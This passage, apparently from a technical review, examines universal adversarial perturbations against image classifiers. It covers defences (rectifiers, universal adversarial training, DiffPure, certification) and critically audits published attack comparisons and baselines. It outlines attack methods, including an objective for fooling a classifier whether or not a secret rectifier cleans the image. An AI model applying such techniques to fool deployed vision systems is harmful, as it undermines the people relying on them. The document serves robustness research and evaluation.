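A stricter test used only images that the classifier gets right without an attack. The defence rates were 93.7% for GoogLeNet and 87.9% for VGG-F. Half of the images were clean. If the classifiers still labelled all of those correctly, GoogLeNet mislabelled 12.6% of the perturbed images and VGG-F mislabelled 24.2%. Using the rectifier on clean images sometimes lowered accuracy by 1–2%, which is why the system has a detector.

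None of these tests was adaptive, because every test pattern was made using an undefended classifier. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the rectifier isn't secret, an attacker could backpropagate through it to find stronger perturbations. They add that their detector would catch stronger perturbations more easily.

That would help if the system rejected suspicious images, but detection only changes which version of the image the classifier receives. An attacker could therefore look for one pattern that works on both versions. With R for the rectifier, the aim would be to

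maximise (1/N) Σᵢ [ℓ(xᵢ + v) + ℓ(R(xᵢ + v))]

If the pattern fools the classifier whether or not the image is rectified, the detector's decision makes no difference. The paper doesn't report such an attack. Shafahi and colleagues cite evidence from image-specific attacks that an attacker who knows about a cleaning network can easily get past it. The published defence rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the rectifier.

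*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) proposes a defence inside the classifier that rebuilds the feature channels universal perturbations disturb most and leaves the others unchanged. An adaptive attacker would backpropagate through the rebuilt channels as through any other part of the network. The attacker might also find a pattern that mainly disturbs the channels the defence leaves unchanged, because the choice of channels depends on the patterns used to build the defence.

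### Universal adversarial training

Instead of cleaning images, Shafahi and colleagues train the classifier to withstand a universal pattern that changes along with it. Write w for the classifier's weights. Training tries to

minimise over w the largest value, over all v with ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ε, of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ + v)

Two earlier groups had set up the problem in the same way, but they ran a new search for a universal pattern after every change to the weights, which made training very slow. Shafahi and colleagues keep one pattern throughout. For each batch of images, the algorithm takes three steps:

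1. Add the current pattern to the images and take an ordinary training step with the weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern, using the new weights.
3. Move every entry of the pattern by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip the pattern to the budget.

Each update step is as large as the whole budget, ε. If the pattern starts at zero, its entries are therefore almost always −ε, 0 or ε, and two consecutive batches can move an entry from one limit to the other. The pattern depends mostly on the last few batches, so it is universal in a weaker sense than one produced by a finished attack. The paper calls it "mini-batch universal".

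This training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A variant updates both the weights and the pattern from a single backward pass, which removes nearly all the extra time.

Shafahi and colleagues tested these methods on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. They computed new universal perturbations on the finished models, which makes the tests adaptive. The table includes two models trained with a separate perturbation for each image.

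| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Image-specific, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Image-specific, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, Adam | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Universal training lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and removes most of the damage from the attack. The seven-step model needed about four times as much computation and was less accurate both with and without the attack. It would still rank first by relative drop in accuracy, at 1.3% against 1.8% for universal training with sign steps, because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Accuracy under attack is a better guide than relative drop for someone who uses the classifier.

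The version that needs less computation has an error rate of 13.9% under attack, compared with 8.2% for the full method. That is about 70% more errors, although the paper describes this version as only slightly less robust.

The choice of attack also affects how robust a model appears. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the universally trained model with the 2017 algorithm, its accuracy stayed at 93.3%, almost the same as on clean images. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 91.8%. SGA and DM-UAP have since outperformed plain gradient ascent on undefended networks, so an up-to-date test would also use them to compute perturbations against the universally trained model.

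Resistance to universal perturbations doesn't carry over to image-specific ones. A 20-step image-specific attack reduced accuracy to 17.2% for the model trained with sign steps and 2.6% for the Adam model, although the two had resisted universal attacks about equally well.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 10/255, universal training reduced clean accuracy more. An ordinary AlexNet was 56.4% accurate on clean images and 3.9% accurate under attack. Universal training changed these figures to 49.5% and 42.0%, a loss of 6.9 points and a gain of 38.1. The version that uses less computation did worse than the full method on both measures, at 48.4% and 28.3%.

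The paper also reports that a universally trained ResNet-101 kept 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary one. It gives no clean accuracy for either, but the larger ResNet-152 in the same paper has a clean accuracy of 76.8%. The universally trained ResNet-101 would therefore have lost very little to the training and the attack combined, whereas AlexNet lost 14.4 points. The ResNet result may be right, but it needs an independent check with a newly computed attack before anyone relies on it.

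A class-wise version of the training keeps one pattern for each class instead of one for all images. In the linear example, a single pattern that lowers every score can cause errors only in class A, so each update trains the network to protect one class at a time. Keeping a pattern for each class could help because the patterns can then raise the loss on A and B in the same batch. The defence still has to be tested against an attack that uses one pattern for all images, since that is the threat it is meant to stop. Measuring accuracy for each class would show whether some classes remain exposed.

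Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, also harden networks against universal attacks, using a version of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean images for the same robustness. They found that the universal perturbations that still fooled their hardened model were clearly visible and showed patterns of the attacker's target scene. Evaluators can learn more from this result than from a single fooling rate, because it describes how conspicuous an attack must be to work.

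### Ordinary adversarial training and its clean error

In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns from a separate perturbation for each image. A network that resisted all such perturbations would also resist every universal one of the same size, but a network that resists universal perturbations may still be fooled by image-specific ones, as the 20-step attack showed. Mummadi and colleagues likewise report that adversarially trained classifiers remain vulnerable to image-specific attacks on a non-negligible share of images but are better at resisting universal perturbations, which have to fool them on many images at once.

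The main obstacle on ImageNet is the perturbation budget. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reduced the computation needed for training by using a single gradient-sign step from a random start. In 12 hours they trained an ImageNet classifier that kept 43% accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 2/255. Universal attacks usually have a budget of 10/255, so this result does not guarantee resistance to them. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that no ImageNet model of the time could resist image-specific attacks at 10/255, which is partly why they trained against universal perturbations alone.

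The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses an adversarially trained model from Wong and colleagues as a victim. The attacks are image-specific, have a budget of 16/255 and are made on an undefended ResNet-50 surrogate. The published success rate is the error under attack, so it includes clean error. Many of the attacks score almost the same against this victim. The single-step attack scores 40.0%, the ten-step attack 39.7% and a ten-step attack with momentum 40.6%.

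The simplest explanation is that the model gets close to 40% of the images wrong without any attack. Wang and colleagues' results don't include this clean error, so it has to be inferred. One attack in the benchmark scores only 38.4%, and attacks rarely lower a model's error by much, so the clean error is probably not much higher than that. An error near 40% is also plausible for this kind of training, which typically lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to about 64% at a budget of 2/255.

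The last column below estimates the share of correctly classified images that each attack causes to be misclassified, assuming a clean error of 38%. MEF searches for perturbations that still work after small changes, OPS applies many random transformations to the images and perturbs them, and DRA retrains the surrogate before attacking it.

| Attack | Published success rate | Correct answers spoiled, if clean error is 38% |
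|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| One step | 40.0% | 3.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 40.6% | 4.2% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 15.5% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52.9% |

Because the published scores include the clean error, they hide how weak the first three attacks are and how much better the last three are. DRA's published score is less than twice that of the ten-step attack, but by this estimate DRA turns roughly twenty times as many correct answers into wrong ones. The estimates for weak attacks are very sensitive to the assumed clean error. If it were 36%, the ten-step attack's figure would double to 5.8%, while DRA's would rise only from 52.9% to 54.4%.

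Targeted attacks help to check how much of an attack's score comes from mistakes the model makes without an attack. Those mistakes seldom match the attacker's chosen class, so they add almost nothing to a targeted attack's score. L2T, an attack that learns how to transform the images, scores 48.6% against this model in its untargeted form and 0.2% in its targeted form. Targeted attacks are harder in any case, so the difference doesn't measure the share of ordinary mistakes, but it is consistent with their making up much of the 48.6%.

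These tests are not adaptive either. The model misclassified 57% of images under the white-box attack by Wong and colleagues, which had a budget of 2/255. Most of the transfer attacks cause fewer errors with eight times that budget. The comparison is loose, because the two papers use different images and may use different versions of the model, but it shows that a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

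### JPEG, NRP and DiffPure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three universal attacks against defences that clean the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail. NRP is a network trained to make the features of a perturbed image match those of the clean one. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by turning noise into images. These are the average fooling rates over five ImageNet networks:

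| Attack | JPEG | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 67.7% | 49.4% | 37.8% |
| SGA | 78.6% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| DM-UAP | 80.1% | 50.9% | 39.7% |

The paper doesn't say which surrogates produced these patterns. The tests were probably white-box with a defence added, since the fooling rates on AlexNet under JPEG exceed 91% and no pattern from another network came near that in the paper's transfer tests. In white-box tests without a defence, the three attacks changed about 92%, 95% and 96% of predictions.

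The attacks keep most of their strength under JPEG compression. NRP and DiffPure appear to work better, but the paper reports neither accuracy on clean images nor the share of labels that each defence changes without an attack. If DiffPure alters a clean photograph of a terrier so that the network labels it a spaniel, the fooling rate can count that change as a success for the attack.

DM-UAP's lead under DiffPure depends on that missing number, the share of clean images whose labels DiffPure changes. If DiffPure changed none, DM-UAP's 39.7% would be a relative lead of 5% over the other attacks' 37.8%. If it changed 30%, DM-UAP would add 9.7 points and the others 7.8, a relative lead of 24%. If it changed 36%, they would add 3.7 and 1.8 points, making DM-UAP about twice as effective. Such small differences could also come from chance, because DiffPure's noise varies from run to run and the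 table doesn't report the spread.

Some evidence suggests that DiffPure changes many labels even when an image has no adversarial perturbation. The three attacks and five networks give 15 fooling rates under DiffPure, all between 36.0% and 41.0%. Under JPEG, the rates for the same attacks range from 42.6% to 93.0%. If the perturbations caused most of the label changes under DiffPure, the rates would probably vary more with the strength of the attack and the choice of network.

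But the 2026 benchmark suggests a lower error rate on clean images. Its ten-step attack caused errors on only 8.7% of images under DiffPure, and the clean error is unlikely to have been much higher. The benchmark's 1,000 images are probably easier to classify than the ImageNet validation set, though, and the two papers may have used different amounts of noise or different classifiers behind the defence. Clean error could therefore account for anywhere from a small part of the 38% in DM-UAP's table to nearly all of it. Running the five networks on clean images passed through DiffPure would show how much.

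The evaluator should also decide which label counts as the original. Comparing k(D(x + v)) with k(x) includes label changes caused by the defence itself. Comparing it with k(D(x)), the label of the cleaned but unattacked image, leaves those changes out. With JPEG at fixed settings, the second comparison finds no label changes when v = 0, but with DiffPure it can, because two runs on the same clean image use different noise and can produce different labels.

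Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not describe an attack computed through any of the three defences. NRP would be the easiest to attack this way, since it is an ordinary network that passes gradients back to the pattern. Attacking through JPEG requires the substitute for rounding, and attacking through DiffPure requires averaging over its noise and a long backward pass through the diffusion model. Even attacks computed without DiffPure can do well against it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS caused errors on 88.9% of images under DiffPure, using only an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. OPS is image-specific and had a larger budget, so a universal pattern may not do as well, but the result suggests that DiffPure's success against some attacks is weak evidence that it will stop others.

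Recent attack papers still test against fairly old defences. The three in DM-UAP's 2025 tests date from 2018 to 2022, as do all five in the 2026 benchmark. Newer vision-language models raise similar issues. To test a defended CLIP encoder, an evaluator could start with the saved patterns in X-TransferBench, but those would test only transfer. An adaptive test would minimise X-Transfer's cosine loss on the defended encoder itself. The evaluator would also need to measure clean zero-shot accuracy on each dataset, since a defence that lowers accuracy only slightly on ImageNet might lower it more on traffic signs or satellite images.

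### Certification

An adaptive attack can only show that a defence fails. If it finds a pattern that lowers accuracy to 70%, the worst possible pattern may lower it further by an unknown amount. Certification proves that no pattern within the budget can lower accuracy below some value. If that value is 55%, the worst-case accuracy lies between 55% and 70%.

Most certification methods consider one image at a time and prove that no perturbation within the budget can change its label. This is stricter than necessary for universal attacks, because it lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each image. For n images, compare these two quantities:

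- Image-specific worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ minᵥ 1[k(xᵢ + v) = y(xᵢ)]
- Universal worst case = minᵥ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[k(xᵢ + v) = y(xᵢ)]

The bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. In the universal version the attacker must use the same v for every image, so worst-case accuracy can't be lower than in the image-specific version and is often higher.

Suppose the linear classifier is again used, this time on 50 images from class A and 50 from class B, and it classifies them all correctly. In each class, 20 images have scores close enough to zero for the budget to change their labels. Certifying the images separately guarantees 60% accuracy. But a pattern that pushes the 20 vulnerable A images across the boundary pushes the B images away from it, so no single pattern can cause more than 20 errors, and the guaranteed accuracy against universal perturbations is 80%.

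Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) addressed the universal case in *Towards robustness certification against universal perturbations*. One way to certify a deep network is to replace each nonlinear part with linear upper and lower bounds. For each image, this gives a lower bound, linear in the shared perturbation v, on how far the correct class's score exceeds those of the other classes. A solver then searches for the single v that makes as many of these bounds as possible negative. The bounds are conservative, so the certified accuracy may be well below the true worst-case accuracy. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) includes the shared perturbation in training, with the aim of making networks easier to certify.

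Such a guarantee covers every pattern within the budget, including ones that no known attack can find, but only for the images in the batch. An evaluator can extend it to new images if the batch is a random sample that played no part in training. The worst pattern for the whole distribution doesn't depend on which images the evaluator draws, so the batch gives a fair estimate of accuracy under that pattern, and the certified value is at most the batch's accuracy under it. By Hoeffding's inequality, accuracy under the worst pattern on the whole distribution is, with 95% confidence, at least the certified value minus √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of images in the batch. The deduction is about 12 percentage points for 100 images and about 4 for 1,000.

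The guarantee doesn't extend to larger budgets, patches or photographs of a different kind. It also needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" would get a perfect certificate against changes of label.

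## Auditing a claim that one attack beats another

Papers on universal perturbations usually use a table of fooling rates to support the claim that a new attack is the best. To judge such a table, a reader has to know who produced each number, on which network and with how much computation. DM-UAP, the attack that varies the surrogate's weights as well as the training images, is a useful example because its paper includes both copied and rerun baselines, along with running times. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an average white-box fooling rate of 95.92% for DM-UAP over five networks, higher than that of seven earlier attacks.

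### Copied and rerun baselines

Most of the baselines in that white-box comparison come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the figures for the 2017 algorithm, including 78.90% on GoogLeNet and 84.00% on ResNet-152. For the transfer comparison, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm themselves and got white-box results of 55.01% on GoogLeNet and 57.36% on ResNet-152.

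Dai and Shu and Liu and colleagues also reran the algorithm, for their papers on Fast-UAP and SGA. All four papers used 10,000 training images, 50,000 validation images and a budget of 10/255, but they report different white-box fooling rates:

| Network | Published in 2017 | Rerun for Fast-UAP | Rerun for SGA | Rerun for DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3% | – | 86.5% | 84.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 87.0% | 74.5% | 55.0% |
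| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 76.1% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | – | 79.4% | 57.4% |

The results for each VGG network lie within about 3 points of one another, while those for GoogLeNet range over 32 points.

DM-UAP's average lead over the 2017 algorithm is 13.5 points with the copied figures and 26.6 points with the rerun ones. It leads in both cases, which is good evidence that it is stronger, but the size of the improvement is uncertain by a factor of about two.

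Papers that copy earlier results can also list a number under the wrong network or get the number itself wrong. The 93.3% in the AlexNet row was measured on CaffeNet, a close relative, so the change of network may explain part of the gap between that figure and the reruns. Poursaeed and colleagues list GAP's 82.7% under "Inception", and they attack Inception v3 elsewhere in their paper. The SGA and DM-UAP papers list the same figure under GoogLeNet, the first network in the Inception family. Poursaeed and colleagues give the 2017 result for VGG-16 as 78.8%, but the original figure is 78.3%.

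### Why the reruns disagree

The stopping rule could explain some of the differences, because the original paper doesn't give the target fooling rate that ended its runs. Dai and Shu set the target to 100% and stopped only when the fooling rate no longer rose. In their tests the algorithm never reached 80% on VGG-16 or VGG-19, but it reached 87% on GoogLeNet. If the VGG networks have a ceiling just below 80%, any reasonably long run will end near it. The fooling rate can rise further on GoogLeNet, so stopping early would reduce the final rate more there.

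Short runs could also explain why the reruns did worse with 500 training images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions using a set of that size. The rerun by Liu and colleagues changed 16.6% and the one by Zhang, Xu and colleagues changed 15.9%, not far above the effect of random noise. If the reruns made a fixed number of passes through the images, the algorithm would have taken only a twentieth of its usual number of steps with 500 images.

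The stopping rule doesn't explain the transfer results, though. These are fooling rates for the 2017 algorithm in the same four papers:

| Test | Published in 2017 | Rerun for Fast-UAP | Rerun for SGA | Rerun for DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet pattern on VGG-16 | 39.2% | 20.7% | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| VGG-16 pattern on GoogLeNet | 56.5% | 65.5% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| VGG-16 pattern on ResNet-152 | 63.4% | – | 29.4% | 31.3% |

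The VGG-16 patterns are about equally strong on VGG-16 itself in all four papers, but they change 56–66% of GoogLeNet's predictions in the two older papers and only 34–36% in the two newer ones. The simplest explanation is that the papers used different versions of GoogLeNet, with different weights or image preprocessing. The official code from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues runs in MATLAB with Caffe or MatConvNet and in Python with TensorFlow, and ready-made networks with the same name can differ between frameworks.

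The two newer papers report very similar results on all three transfer tests, so they probably used the same networks. If so, the gap of almost 20 points between their white-box results on GoogLeNet more likely comes from how they ran the algorithm. The GoogLeNet used for DM-UAP isn't unusually hard to attack, since plain gradient ascent changed 86.1% of its predictions.

These explanations are inferences, but they can be tested. The official code includes the patterns computed in 2017. An evaluator could add the original GoogLeNet pattern to the validation images and run the altered images through the GoogLeNet used in the newer papers. A fooling rate near 78.9% would suggest that the networks are equivalent and the reruns were weak, while a much lower rate would suggest that the networks differ.

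The fair baseline depends on the cause. If the DM-UAP transfer table had used the published 2017 figures and treated CaffeNet as AlexNet, as the white-box table does, the old algorithm would have beaten DM-UAP in five of the 20 transfer cells. Without the CaffeNet figures, it would still have won in two. Its VGG-16 pattern changed 63.4% of ResNet-152's predictions, compared with 50.0% for DM-UAP's, and its VGG-19 pattern changed 58.0%, compared with 55.8%. If the newer ResNet-152 is harder to fool, the published figures are unfair to DM-UAP and the rerun is the better baseline.

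### When only some rivals are rerun

Zhang, Xu and colleagues copied published results for most of the rival attacks in DM-UAP's white-box table, but they ran SGA's official code themselves. They report an average fooling rate of 94.98% for SGA, nearly a percentage point below DM-UAP's 95.92%. However, Liu and colleagues had published an average of 95.93% for SGA with momentum. If the table had used that figure, the two attacks would have been almost tied.

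SGA with momentum is arguably the closer match, because DM-UAP's optimiser, Adam, also uses momentum. The published average for SGA without momentum is 95.29%. But adding momentum slightly weakened SGA when Zhang, Xu and colleagues used AlexNet and VGG-16 as joint surrogates, so it might not have helped in their white-box tests either. The white-box fooling rates of 100 patterns from the NAG generator had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a difference of a point or less is weak evidence without repeated runs.

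The DM-UAP paper also gives two different fooling rates for SGA on GoogLeNet, 90.64% in the white-box table and 88.46% in the transfer table. Its SGA figures for the other four networks match between the tables. Liu and colleagues published the same 90.64% for SGA without momentum, so that figure may have been copied from their paper.

For AT-UAP, the copied and rerun figures are close in white-box tests but not in transfer tests. Its average white-box rate is 94.9% in the original results and 94.7% in the rerun for DM-UAP. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its average rate on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 is 48.8% in the original results, as copied by Liu and colleagues, but 40.4% in the rerun.

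This difference changes a ranking from the transfer section, which used the rerun figures and put AT-UAP's VGG-16 pattern behind plain gradient ascent on those three networks. With the original figures, AT-UAP would lead plain ascent by 5.9 points and roughly equal SGA. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observe that AT-UAP sometimes does worse than plain ascent, but this may partly reflect how they ran it.

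DM-UAP's table omits Fast-UAP. Dai and Shu report that Fast-UAP changed 94.9% of GoogLeNet's predictions, more than DM-UAP's 93.3%. But the 2017 algorithm also did unusually well on Dai and Shu's version of GoogLeNet. On VGG-16, Fast-UAP changed only 84.5% of predictions, compared with DM-UAP's 98.4%. Copying the GoogLeNet figure into the table would have made Fast-UAP look like the strongest attack on that network, with little evidence that it was.

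Copying published figures can be reasonable. An attack's inventors have good reason to tune it well, so their figures are often a demanding baseline, whereas a rival's rerun may use poor settings. For the 2017 algorithm, copying made the comparison harder for DM-UAP, since the published rates exceed the rerun's in all five rows. The budget and images also match across these papers, and Liu and colleagues say they kept the usual budget for fair comparison with previous work. But a matching budget doesn't make the comparison fair if the networks differ.

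### Equal epochs, unequal numbers of updates

Zhang, Xu and colleagues emphasise their results with few training images. With 500 images, they report that DM-UAP beats the state of the art by an average of 12.108 percentage points. This average covers all five surrogates and victims, including white-box tests.

That comparison is with SGA, but AT-UAP was the strongest earlier attack with 500 images. DM-UAP averages 66.0%, AT-UAP 56.3% and SGA 53.9%, so DM-UAP leads AT-UAP by 9.7 points and SGA by 12.1. A large part of the lead over SGA comes from one surrogate, ResNet-152, where the gap is 26.4 points. Without that surrogate, the average lead over SGA falls to 8.5 points. With 10,000 images and all five surrogates, it is 2.8 points.

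With the smaller training set, an attack has less variety to learn from and also makes only a twentieth of the updates. In 20 epochs with batches of 125, it makes 1,600 updates on 10,000 images (80 per epoch) and 80 updates on 500 images (4 per epoch).

These are the white-box fooling rates from the paper:

| Surrogate | Plain ascent, 10,000 images | Plain ascent, 500 images | SGA, 500 images | AT-UAP, 500 images | DM-UAP, 500 images |
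|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.3% | 89.2% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.1% | 55.4% | 68.1% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 92.8% | 73.1% | 92.6% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 92.9% | 65.5% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.3% | 18.9% | 43.0% | 80.5% | 83.9% |

The pattern that plain ascent made using ResNet-152 changed only 18.9% of that network's predictions, but 30.2% of AlexNet's and 27.3% of VGG-16's. If the main problem were overfitting to the surrogate, the pattern should have done better on ResNet-152 than on networks that played no part in making it. It seems more likely that the optimisation had hardly started.

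However, the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also tested plain ascent with 500 images in batches of 250. If they kept their usual 20 epochs, the attack made only 40 updates, yet its average white-box rate was 63.0%, compared with 60.4% in the DM-UAP paper. Weng and colleagues found that even 100 images were enough for a high fooling rate on ResNet-50 when they optimised a pattern directly with Adam.

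The optimiser may matter as much as the number of updates. On ResNet-152 with 500 images, the two attacks that use Adam, AT-UAP and DM-UAP, exceeded 80%, while the two that move by the sign of the gradient stayed below 45%. Comparing DM-UAP with plain ascent using Adam, on the same 500 images, would separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of DM-UAP's changes to the weights and images.

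### What a run at equal compute would decide

The attacks also do different amounts of work per update. With 10,000 images and VGG-16 as the surrogate, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report these running times and average fooling rates over the five networks:

| Attack | Running time | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 28 minutes | 60.9% |
| AT-UAP | 1 hour 13 minutes | 61.2% |
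| SGA | 1 hour 29 minutes | 67.1% |
| DM-UAP | 2 hours 21 minutes | 69.8% |

DM-UAP took five times as long as plain ascent. Compared with SGA, it took 1.6 times as long and used about twice as much memory. Each DM-UAP update needs 21 backward passes through the network because of its inner steps on the weights and images, while plain ascent needs one. The running time grew much less than the number of passes, perhaps because loading images and other fixed overhead take up much of the 28 minutes.

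In the time DM-UAP needs, plain ascent could run for about 100 epochs instead of 20, making about 8,000 updates, and SGA could run for about 32 epochs. The published table doesn't show whether the extra time would close the gap, because either attack may already have stopped improving.

Two further runs would help test the small-sample claim. The first would train plain ascent for 400 epochs on the 500 images, so that it makes 1,600 updates, as many as it makes with 10,000 images. At the reported speed, this would take about 28 minutes. The second would give every attack as much computing time as DM-UAP. Both should record the fooling rate on the 500 training images as well as on the validation images.

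If plain ascent's fooling rate on ResNet-152's validation images rose from 18.9% towards 90%, the published gap would mostly reflect how quickly each attack converges. If plain ascent fooled the network on the training images but failed on the validation images, it would be overfitting, and DM-UAP's lead would be good evidence that varying the weights and images helps a pattern generalise. If the fooling rate stayed low on both sets, the step size or optimiser would probably be the cause.

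The DM-UAP ablations partly address the objection about computation. Alternating single steps on the weights and images did worse than taking no such steps, so extra gradient computations do not help by themselves. But the ablations don't show what would happen if the attacker used that computation for more updates of the pattern. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this for SGA by applying its inner steps as ordinary updates, which produced a clearly weaker pattern.

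Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the extra computing time is negligible because the attacker computes a universal pattern only once. That is a fair defence of DM-UAP as a practical attack, because two hours is not long for a pattern that will work on any number of images. But by the same reasoning, rival attacks could also run for longer, and there is no reason to stop plain ascent after 28 minutes. Liu and colleagues defend their comparison on the grounds that they gave SGA and plain ascent the same number of updates. This controls for how often the pattern changes, but not for the amount of computation behind each change.

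### Six losses under the same rules

Rerunning every attack with the same images, networks and schedule avoids most of these problems. Weng and colleagues did this for six untargeted loss functions. They optimised a pattern directly with each loss, then trained a generator with the same loss. Each test used 20,000 images, either from the ImageNet training set or from MSCOCO (COCO), a dataset the attacked networks were not trained on. Every attack ran for 5 epochs with batches of 20 (5,000 updates), using Adam and a budget of 10/255.

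All six losses appeared in earlier sections: GD-UAP's feature loss, the cosine loss, the logit margin, ordinary cross-entropy, the least-likely-class loss and the relative cross-entropy of *Cross-Domain Transferability*. The table shows white-box fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images, averaged over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

| Loss | Direct, ImageNet | Direct, COCO | Generator, ImageNet | Generator, COCO |
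|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 89.97% | 90.02% | 92.18% | 93.37% |
| Cosine | 96.11% | 95.56% | 95.59% | 96.07% |
| Logit margin | 88.25% | 77.50% | 97.91% | 96.72% |
| Cross-entropy | 94.21% | 93.27% | 98.95% | 98.86% |
| Least-likely class | 87.93% | 85.44% | 87.77% | 85.87% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 94.20% | 93.96% | 98.49% | 95.85% |

With ImageNet training images, the cosine loss ranks first in direct optimisation but fourth with a generator. The margin loss rises from fifth to third, and its fooling rate is almost 10 points higher with a generator. Testing the two losses in only one set-up would therefore give the opposite conclusion from testing them in the other.

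Losses can be compared fairly within a column, but comparing direct optimisation with generators is unfair because these generators take the image as input. Weng and colleagues say they chose this design because it is more common.

The same losses rank differently again in transfer tests. These averages cover four victims, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with ImageNet training images:

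| Loss | ResNet-50 surrogate, direct | ResNet-50 surrogate, generator | VGG-19 surrogate, direct | VGG-19 surrogate, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 35.09% | 73.68% | 45.30% | 47.28% |
| Cosine | 71.32% | 73.33% | 64.07% | 56.76% |
| Logit margin | 57.03% | 76.05% | 43.59% | 49.27% |
| Cross-entropy | 59.93% | 77.63% | 52.79% | 60.82% |
| Least-likely class | 57.27% | 70.51% | 51.96% | 58.41% |
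| Relative cross-entropy | 61.53% | 74.06% | 50.72% | 60.14% |

The cosine loss leads by about 10 points on both surrogates with direct optimisation, but cross-entropy is best on both with a generator. The feature loss gains most from the switch to a generator, rising from 35% to 74% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but by only two points with VGG-19.

### Checking the stated conclusions

Weng and colleagues conclude that the cosine loss has the highest overall fooling rate across two set-ups, direct optimisation and training a generator. Their tables support this only for direct optimisation. With a generator, cross-entropy beats the cosine loss by more than 3 percentage points in white-box tests on ImageNet, and the cosine loss ranks fifth of six in transfer from ResNet-50.

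The claim that the margin loss is consistently more successful in both targeted and untargeted attacks is harder to defend. In direct untargeted attacks, the margin loss came fifth of six with ImageNet images and last with COCO images. The targeted results are averages over eight target classes, with the margin loss compared to two kinds of cross-entropy. In direct white-box tests, the margin loss was slightly ahead, at 78.1% against about 76.6% for the others. With a generator and COCO images, it was last, at 70.2% against about 73.3%.

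The margin loss does have an advantage in targeted transfer from ResNet-50. With a generator trained on ImageNet images, attacks using the margin loss succeeded on 21.5% of images, compared with 12.7% and 14.5% for the two cross-entropy losses. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, attacks using any of the three losses succeeded on less than 2%. The evidence therefore supports the margin loss for one surrogate and one type of attack.

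Weng and colleagues write that direct optimisation and generators do not differ significantly in fooling rate. Averaged over the six losses, the gap is 3.4 points in white-box tests on ImageNet but 17.2 points in transfer from ResNet-50. They note elsewhere that the generators transfer better.

The paper's conclusion that COCO images can replace the original training data is better supported. In white-box tests, replacing ImageNet with COCO changed the average fooling rate by less than 3 points for every loss except the margin loss in direct optimisation. With that loss, the fooling rate fell by 10.8 points on average and by 14.4 on ResNet-50. One possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that COCO images often contain several objects, so the networks may classify them with less confidence, and more images may reach the floor of the margin loss early and stop contributing.

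Proxy data sometimes lowered the rate more in transfer tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rate for generators trained with relative cross-entropy fell from 74.1% to 66.5%, while the rates for the cosine loss and cross-entropy hardly changed. An evaluator without the original images can therefore use COCO, but should choose the loss carefully.

The ranking changes again when the networks are defended. Weng and colleagues computed patterns on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on eight defended versions, without recomputing them for each defence. For generators trained on ImageNet images, the least-likely-class loss has the highest average fooling rate over the eight, 39.8%, although it came last against undefended networks. The cosine loss averages 38.3%, so the claim that it is also strongest against defences holds for direct optimisation but not for generators.

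Finally, they find GoogLeNet difficult to attack and suggest that its inception modules could help in designing robust networks. How difficult GoogLeNet appears to attack depends on which other victims are in the comparison. Among their four victims, GoogLeNet had the lowest fooling rate for every pattern from ResNet-50. But DM-UAP's VGG-16 pattern changed more of GoogLeNet's predictions (57.2%) than of ResNet-152's (50.0%). Comparing whole networks also doesn't isolate the effect of the inception module, since the networks differ in depth, size and training too.

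### The five usual victims

AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 date from 2012 to 2015. Both SGA in 2023 and DM-UAP in 2025 use all five for their main comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues justify their models and images as consistent with previous work. Sharing a set of networks helps readers follow progress since 2017 and lets researchers with little computing power take part. But reruns of the 2017 algorithm suggest that results for the same network name may not be comparable, which weakens the case for reusing these networks.

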